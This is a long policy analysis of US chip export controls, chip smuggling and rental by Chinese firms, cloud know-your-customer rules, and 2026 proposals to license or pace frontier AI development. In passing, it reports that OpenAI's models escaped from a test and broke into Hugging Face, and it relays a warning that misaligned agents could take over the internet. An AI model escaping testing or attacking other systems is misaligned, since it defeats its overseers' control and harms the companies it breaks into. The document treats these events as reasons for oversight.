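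Most of China's chip shortage comes from the controls on lithography machines and memory, as ITIF's position would suggest. The controls on finished chips stop China from making up the shortfall with imports. They also give Huawei guaranteed customers, so they hinder Huawei less than they hinder the companies that would rather buy from Nvidia.

### How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

No one has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That averages 225,000 a year, about as many as SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could finish in 2025. Huawei's best chip at the time performed only 60% as well as an H100 in DeepSeek's tests, so smuggling may have added more computing power than Huawei did.

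Customs records are consistent with this. Over the same two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Such mismatches can have innocent causes, such as countries recording goods in transit differently, but this one is very large.

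*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Kondi, who works for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also examined who owned an importer that had bought $4.6 billion of equipment. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives the same figure for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented its servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies and was at the centre of Nvidia's November scandal.

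Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting is less valuable to China than owning, because a foreign government can order the data centre to stop. Renting chips wasn't generally illegal, so a large part of this computing power came through a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so this would be equivalent to about a million of them. (The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry.)

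These figures show that many chips get past the controls, but not that the controls are useless. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief wanted controls to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale", and prices suggest that they do. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Some of that increase came from Beijing's own limits on legal imports.

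### Why are Chinese models so close?

The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate it grows 25-fold in about 2.2 years, so if China's developers had one twenty-fifth as much computing power as America's, and nothing else mattered, they would be about that far behind. The measured gap for the best Chinese open models is about three to seven months.

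This comparison is crude because it uses one year of Huawei's and Nvidia's output, and many of Nvidia's chips run models for customers instead of training them. But the difference is large enough to need explaining. Smuggled and rented chips account for part of it, and distillation probably accounts for some more. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

DeepSeek's V3 reduced the computation it needed by using only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Those who argue that export controls speed up the race see this efficiency as a direct result of the controls, because a company short of chips has to economise. They are probably partly right, but American companies also save money by economising, and once DeepSeek had published its methods, companies with far more chips could use them too. If both sides become more efficient, efficiency can't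 easily close the gap in computing power.

DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the paper accompanying its V3.2 model in December 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The company might be exaggerating to win support in Beijing or sympathy abroad, but its complaint fits the black-market prices for chips and the rush to rent them in Southeast Asia.

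The shortage was also one of several reasons Chinese companies published their weights. The controls were meant to deny computing power to the Chinese government, but they may have unintentionally encouraged Chinese companies to release capable models that anyone can use.

### What did the H200 sales change?

The H200 sales tested both sides' predictions. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make on its own in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. It also thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

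Washington then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 chips were waiting there and several internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

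If that count is right, the chips in Hong Kong had about 80% as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026. (An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so it is equivalent to two Ascend 950s.) But the count comes from two anonymous sources, and it looks high. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October. At the previous year's unofficial prices, $2.4 billion would buy only about a tenth of the stockpile. Nvidia must have sold the rest earlier or for much less, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources said.

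Beijing's instructions to companies suggest that it limited purchases of Nvidia chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. Officials told developers they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese chips. China would get Nvidia chips where its own were weakest and keep a market for Huawei everywhere else. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but its restraint is hard to explain as a negotiating tactic because it had already obtained a much better chip than the one it refused.

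This also counts against the argument that sales would keep China dependent. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no plans to resume, though it didn't explain why. Chinese companies still wanted its products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful graphics card that needed no special permission from Washington, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The companies would probably have come to depend on Nvidia if Beijing had let them.

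The sales had less effect on the race than either side predicted. They did not give China a large amount of computing power or slow its effort to replace Nvidia. Some of that may change, because Beijing could release the chips from Hong Kong at any time.

### Would China have raced anyway?

China had decided to compete long before October 2022. Its government made semiconductors a priority in the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, and in 2017 it set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. Huawei responded by developing its own chips, and in 2023 it released a smartphone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, as Brookings recounts.

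CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a "whole-of-nation effort" to become independent of Western chips. The controls probably did not create this ambition, since China's plans of 2015 and 2017 came before them. But they may have led more companies to share it. Tech Policy Press argues that the controls helped persuade Chinese companies, many of which had preferred American chips, that self-sufficiency had become necessary.

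Without the controls, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably have built models just as eagerly, with far more Nvidia chips. The Chinese chip industry would have had less money and fewer customers. The controls made China a weaker competitor in models for now and probably a stronger one in chips later.

It is harder to show that the controls led developers to race by cutting safety work. Moonshot removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. These precautions were modest, and the companies might have done more if they had had more chips to spare for testing. Still, the precautions suggest that pressure to catch up had not made either company abandon caution.

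The export controls do not require American AI companies to use the country's lead in chips to slow development, and the White House was not asking them to. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A company can evidently slow down while it has a lead, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

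Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the current debate over the controls. If AI does much of the research, the side with more chips can run more researchers, and a small lead may grow. That strengthens the case for using the controls to win the race. It also makes falling behind more frightening, so recursive self-improvement could increase both the lead and the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

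### Have the controls helped or hindered talks?

The United States and China have talked about AI safety despite the controls. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Within weeks, Biden tightened the already strict controls again.

A new round of US-China AI talks followed Washington's relaxation of its rules on the H200 chip. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold the talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The two sides met in September during trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*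 (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily, described the wider consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive.

The United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The two governments agreed to keep talking, but mistrust remained an obstacle, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump and Xi then ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

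The talks followed the H200 decision, which suggests that looser controls might have helped bring them about. But there were other reasons to talk in 2026. AI models had become much better at hacking, and OpenAI's had broken into another company's systems. This very likely worried officials in both countries.

The controls also gave Washington something to offer. Roytburg reported that loosening them was one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. The United States could use this in a negotiation if it were willing to trade chips for safety commitments. But in the January decision it traded them mostly for money and a better commercial relationship, and it is difficult to get safety commitments for a concession it has already made.

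Resentment of the controls has also spread to the wider debate about AI safety. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan had just helped China found an international AI organisation with 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. A government that already suspects American safety proposals are meant to hold other countries back can easily cite the chip controls as an example.

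*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy. The September talks show that cooperation is still possible during a race, at least on something as limited as an alert system. Sharing research or inspecting each other's data centres would require far more trust. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

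Beijing has broken off security talks over other disputes before, including in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, two months after the AI talks, so those talks are not evidence of how Beijing will react to the new rules. On the evidence so far, the controls have not prevented narrow agreements, but they have probably made broader ones harder to reach.

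*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest alone. If so, the United States and China would need less goodwill than critics of the controls suppose, but each would still need confidence that the other was complying. The controls could help with this, because a country's training is easier to check when it has fewer chips and depends on a few known suppliers, though a large smuggling network makes checking much harder.

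### Effects on each danger

Export controls limit misuse by the Chinese state mainly by limiting its scale. A government with a tenth as many chips can run about a tenth as many copies of a model, so it can closely monitor fewer people or attack fewer networks at once. The controls are less effective against the state's most important projects, because Beijing can give the army or the security services first claim on a million Chinese chips and leave private companies with the shortage.

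The same gap could give the American government and a few American companies more AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much one trusts them and the laws that restrain them. Countries other than the United States and China may be safer if one side has most of the chips than if the race is close, but they would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

Chip export controls do very little directly against criminals and terrorists. A small group can run GLM-5.3 on five gaming graphics cards, and no export control is likely to stop it from getting them. Indirectly, the controls may delay the next powerful Chinese open model, giving defenders more time to fix their software, but they also give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights.

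The effect on misalignment is the most uncertain because it depends on how developers respond to the controls. A longer American lead would reduce the risk if American developers jointly used the extra time for testing and research. If they compete with one another as hard as before, the lead doesn't improve safety, while Chinese developers may take more risks to catch up and share less about what goes wrong. The case for the controls as protection against misaligned AI therefore depends on a second policy that makes American companies use the time this way.

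## Should cloud companies have to identify who trains AI on their machines?

Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have usually been able to rent them. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but it apparently never finished the rule. In November 2026 it instead required licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

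*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, but a data centre in Malaysia generally did not need one to let a company in Shanghai use the same chip.

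### From hackers to AI training

The proposal for identity checks began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American cloud company and sell it on, often without recording who their customers are. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning they rent out servers and storage on which customers run their own software.

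Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. It had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order added AI to the task, on the grounds that foreign hackers might rent computing power to train models that would aid or automate their attacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, combined the two orders in one proposal:

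- American cloud companies would have to run a customer identification programme, verifying the identity of every foreign customer and keeping records.
- They would have to make their foreign resellers do the same, and stop supplying any reseller that did not report its customers' large training runs.
- They would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.
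- Commerce could order them to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner with a record of malicious activity, or for people in a country where many customers or resellers were involved in such activity.

Commerce would have to investigate before using the last of these powers, but a single finding could affect every customer in a country, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

### One customer, from sign-up to report

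Suppose the proposal had taken effect and a company in São Paulo opened a cloud account to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider would have to find out whether the company or its ultimate owners were foreign. It would then collect the company's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and verify its identity. Commenters had told Commerce that providers normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment.

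The provider would only have to keep its records up to date while the company ran ordinary software, but it would have to report a large training run. Commerce planned to define "large" itself and revise the definition as technology changed. In the meantime, the 2023 order counted a run as large if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

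An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it would take about 100,000 of them to reach the second figure. If the company rented 110,000 and used them at 40% of their maximum speed, the run would take

(2 × 10²⁶) ÷ (110,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 4.5 million seconds,

or about 53 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, it would cost roughly $350 million.

The provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce who the customer was and describe the training run. If the customer had rented through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would report to the American provider, which would pass the report on to Commerce.

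The company didn't need permission to keep training, and Commerce could cut it off only for malicious cyber activity, not because its model looked dangerous. The report would warn officials, but they would need some other legal power to act on it.

Very few customers can spend $350 million on a training run, so the reports would have burdened hardly anyone. But the provisional threshold for a report, 10²⁶ operations, would also have missed important models. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the R1 model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, took about a thirtieth of that to train.

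### What a cloud company can see

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for such a scheme in a 2023 paper on know-your-customer rules for computing providers. They said it could be more precise than export controls, because a provider can cut off one customer while still serving everyone else in the same country. A provider can also end a rental at any time, whereas the US government can't recall a chip after Nvidia has sold it. A customer whose rental ends will still keep any model it has already trained and downloaded. Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a high threshold of computing power, which would spare most customers.

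In 2024 Heim, Egan and several colleagues described four jobs that cloud companies could do for a regulator: protect models and data centres from attack, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by refusing service. They argued that the companies could do much of this without reading a customer's data or code. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. Patterns in chip and network use can also help it distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

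An identification requirement would help against misuse if a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group tried to train a dangerous model on rented chips. It would help less against misalignment, because a provider can measure how much computing power goes into a model but not whether the model has aims its developer didn't intend. Still, a regulator can't ask for safety tests of a model it doesn't know exists, so records of large training runs could support other rules on misalignment.

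The same arrangement would give more responsibility to companies that are already very powerful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while developing models of their own. They can already see the size of a rival's training run, so the proposed checks wouldn't tell them much more about that. But a duty to judge whether customers are suspicious would give them a respectable reason to ask a rival awkward questions or delay its work. A law could reduce this danger by limiting the questions and keeping the answers from the provider's own AI developers.

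### Who would bear the cost?

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said it had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on businesses, users' privacy and ultimately national security. Its members would have had to pay for the checks, but privacy was a reasonable concern whatever their motives, since a provider can't find its foreign customers without asking every customer where they are from. A dissident running a website from abroad might also have good reasons not to give an American company a verified name and address.

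The 2021 order required providers to limit access to the information they collected, but American law enforcement could still obtain some of it. Several commenters wanted the rules to make this easier. They complained that European privacy law had made it harder for police to find out who owned an internet domain. Others worried that the rules would conflict with European or Californian privacy law.

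Most commenters in 2021 expected any rule to burden providers, and many feared high costs. Identity checks have costs that don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A programme that cost $1 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a cloud company with $20 million in sales, but 0.001% at one with $100 billion. Commerce proposed to consider a provider's size, and to exempt providers that could show they followed good practices against abuse. A large company with a compliance department would probably also find it easier than a small one to apply for the exemption.

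Most of the cost comes from the part of the proposal aimed at hackers. Only a provider with around 100,000 advanced chips in one place could host a training run that met the provisional test, so a small web-hosting company would never have had to report one. A scheme like Egan and Heim's, which exempted ordinary accounts, would therefore favour the largest providers much less, but it would do almost nothing about hackers who rent a few cheap servers.

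### Would customers leave or hide?

Foreign customers could avoid American rules by using foreign clouds. Commenters warned Commerce in 2021 that even the threat of being cut off might drive customers away from American companies. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity checks in their comment on the 2024 proposal. But they advised Commerce not to monitor AI training until allies had agreed to adopt complementary rules.

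In early 2024 this advice may have been too cautious for the largest training runs, because hardly any foreign cloud company could offer 100,000 of the best chips. The case for it has since grown stronger. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of Nvidia's November scandal, bought $4.6 billion of equipment. If foreign clouds keep growing like this, a rule that covers only American providers and their resellers will miss more and more training.

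A customer could also stay with an American provider and lie about its identity. Some of the 2021 commenters thought identity checks wouldn't work because capable hackers could get around them. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF shared the government's aim but also expected the proposed measures to fail. A hacker needs only a stolen identity and a small server. A $350 million training run is much harder to hide, but the customer might still use a chain of shell companies to hide who was paying for it.

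A customer could also have avoided a report by splitting its training run between two data centres. The provisional test counted only clusters in a single data centre, so the chips at each site could have stayed below 10²⁰ operations per second. Splitting a run slows training because the chips must exchange results over longer distances, but a customer that wanted to avoid being identified might have accepted the delay.

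The checks would still be useful despite these objections, because they would make evasion more expensive and leave records for investigators, as checks at banks do. But to get early warning of dangerous training, a government would have to compare records from different providers, which means a central database of customers. The database would make the scheme more effective against misuse and also more useful to officials who wanted to watch lawful companies.

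### Why only foreigners?

The proposal relied partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats from abroad. It therefore didn't cover domestic customers, except that cloud companies had to verify that they were domestic. A terrorist group in Ohio could have trained a model on the same 110,000 chips as the company in São Paulo without the cloud company having to report it.

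The restriction to foreigners makes even less sense for misalignment, since a badly trained model is no safer when its developer is American. American companies build the most capable models, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Biden's order had partly dealt with this by separately requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, wherever they trained the models. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, of any nationality, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, left out this requirement.

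Covering Americans would have made the rule more useful, but it would have made surveillance a bigger concern. The government would have learned about every large training run by its own citizens, including political opponents of the administration. Limiting reports to the customer's identity and the approximate computing power would reduce this problem but not solve it.

### What became of the proposal

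Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction to require training reports. Trump's 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could still have issued a final rule on identity checks, but apparently it didn't.

BIS instead relied on guidance, issuing three documents when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes them as part of a shift towards self-monitoring by industry. One warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese-headquartered customers and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Another listed warning signs, such as a data centre that couldn't show it had enough electricity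 and cooling for the chips it ordered.

Under export law, a company that ignores such signs may be treated as if it knew the truth. The guidance therefore gave cloud companies a reason to investigate suspicious customers, but it did not tell them to verify every foreign customer or report large training runs. A Chinese AI company with no known military connection could keep renting their machines.

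In further guidance in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters needed a licence for advanced chips meant for a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going somewhere else. But data centre operators acting in good faith could keep running the chips they had.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, set out in the Federal Register, required the Chinese buyer to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, even though American cloud companies had no comparable general duty.

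In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer complained that adversaries could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce, a far weaker measure than the compulsory reports of 2024. It might help a provider that wants to warn the government but fears its customer would sue, though it wouldn't help with providers that prefer not to know about misuse.

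### The Remote Access Security Act

The more important bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to American technology as it controls exports. Its Senate sponsors, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden, pointed out that the 2018 export law does not explicitly address remote access (Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

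The House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee by 51 votes to 0 in April 2025, as FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and the full House by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* shows.

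The bill would give BIS the authority to write rules, which might include identity checks, licences or a ban on particular customers, but it would not itself require cloud companies to identify anyone. That authority would give controls on rented chips a firmer legal basis and make it easier to deny a hostile government computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act could also give the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a great deal of power over other kinds of software, because it covers remote access to controlled "items", not only chips. When Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models in June, critics argued that using a model over the internet was not an export. The bill would weaken that argument if BIS controlled the technology involved. The Senate could limit the bill to large amounts of computing power if it wanted to stop Chinese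 companies from renting chips but did not want to make such orders easier.

The Senate had not passed the bill as of early December 2026. It was not among the three chip measures that supporters moved to attach to the annual defence bill in July, but lawmakers were still pressing for it in November.

### A licence instead of a report

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Kimi K3's release in July, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then made new restrictions look much more likely.

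On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres before the rules changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. They said one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad, other companies had contacted data centres, and smaller AI developers were considering deals in Southeast Asia. The sources said the companies feared the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act.

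BIS acted a few days later without waiting for Congress, by controlling where chips go rather than declaring remote access to be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to data centres that serve companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The requirement took effect on 19 November. A foreign data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago.

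The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s, while the 2023 order's provisional test required a cluster roughly 130 times as large. Some serious training would still be possible below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 H200s, which calculate about as fast as the chips it used, could do the same work in about five months without a licence.

BIS anticipated that companies would split their work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites connected to share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and train a different model at each. The providers might not know about the company's other rentals, because the rule creates no central record of customers.

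To comply, data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. In practice, this is a know-your-customer rule, though a narrower one than Commerce proposed in 2024. It is designed to find Chinese companies rather than to warn the government about every foreigner who trains a large model. A Russian company would also be covered, because Russia is under a US arms embargo, but the company in São Paulo could rent 110,000 chips without anyone reporting it.

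The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, so companies such as ByteDance don't need a licence to recommend videos. But chips that recommend videos can also train language models, so a data centre may have to monitor how its customer uses them. The methods that Heim and colleagues described might help, though monitoring would be much harder if the customer were determined to disguise its work.

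The rule applies to chip exports and to transfers of chips in foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. If so, a Chinese AI company that can no longer rent enough chips in Malaysia may still be able to rent them in Virginia, unless the provider knows of a prohibited military or weapons use. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider in Virginia to identify the company and report its largest training runs. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS require a licence for such rentals.

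Foreign data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. BIS will consider each application individually, so some rentals may continue. It is accepting public comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

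## Would licensing or pacing frontier AI protect the public or entrench a few firms?

A licensing system would limit which models American companies could train on their own machines, which the chip and cloud rules do not. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for something close to such a system, and the heads of rival companies also called for limits on AI development. Supporters hope such limits would stop anyone from building an AI that people can't control. Opponents suspect the companies want the government to protect them from competitors.

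### Licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could take away the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers. He said the rules shouldn't slow down small startups or open-source projects.

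Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would control AI. Sam Altman expected only a small number to build the best models. He saw dangers in this but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. This points to a problem with licensing, since an agency that finds a few companies easier to supervise than many has little reason to license more.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made a more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people are using it, and that models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They wanted experts to set safety standards, developers to report to the government, and an authority to enforce the standards, possibly through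 licences. Unlike most lawsuits, a licence lets the government act before harm occurs.

Mozilla published the best-known reply that October, the day before the first international AI safety summit. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies both published open models.

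Congress did not create the agency. A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which didn't even require a licence.

### The call for a slower pace

The idea returned in 2026 under the name "pacing", meaning limiting how fast AI improves without stopping it. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Within a week, more than 1,300 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

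Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the open letter from frontier lab employees as a request for help building tools that might one day become necessary. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it on similar terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

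Altman said the break-in had made OpenAI pause its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to those that don't.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to pace frontier AI, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Others could reasonably dispute the date he forecast, but the Hugging Face break-in had at least shown that the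 misalignment was real.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other bad behaviour. He expected an extra year or two to be far more useful now. His plan had three steps: place outside evaluators in every frontier company, agree on limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

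The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They had not agreed on how to slow down. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents attacked proposals that supporters had never made, and supporters promised benefits that might never come.

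### What would Amodei's plan do?

Amodei became more specific on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation.

Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally. An assessment just before release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

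Under outside testing, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Commerce Department had shut off two of his company's models in June without publishing its evidence.

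Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, and check that its safety measures do what the company says. Bank supervisors already work this way. A company can write a reassuring report about a training process that would alarm an evaluator working on site. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

Under a proposed speed limit, a company that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people time to discover that a model had bad aims before it could pass them on to its successors.

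Under capability thresholds, an agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability unless their developers had improved safety and security to match. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). A limit on computing power would be easier to measure, though, because an agency can count chips more reliably than it can judge whether safeguards are good enough.

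Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, says the blocking power and the thresholds add up to "something close to a license to train". They would go further than most licences for finished products, because the government could stop a company from making the product at all.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before going past each limit. They warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *AI leaders beg* (2026). But Parekh points out that OpenAI proposes no waiting period and doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

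### Would it slow AI down enough?

Some of the harshest critics of Amodei's plan think it is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the plan's assessments, tests and evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a pause.

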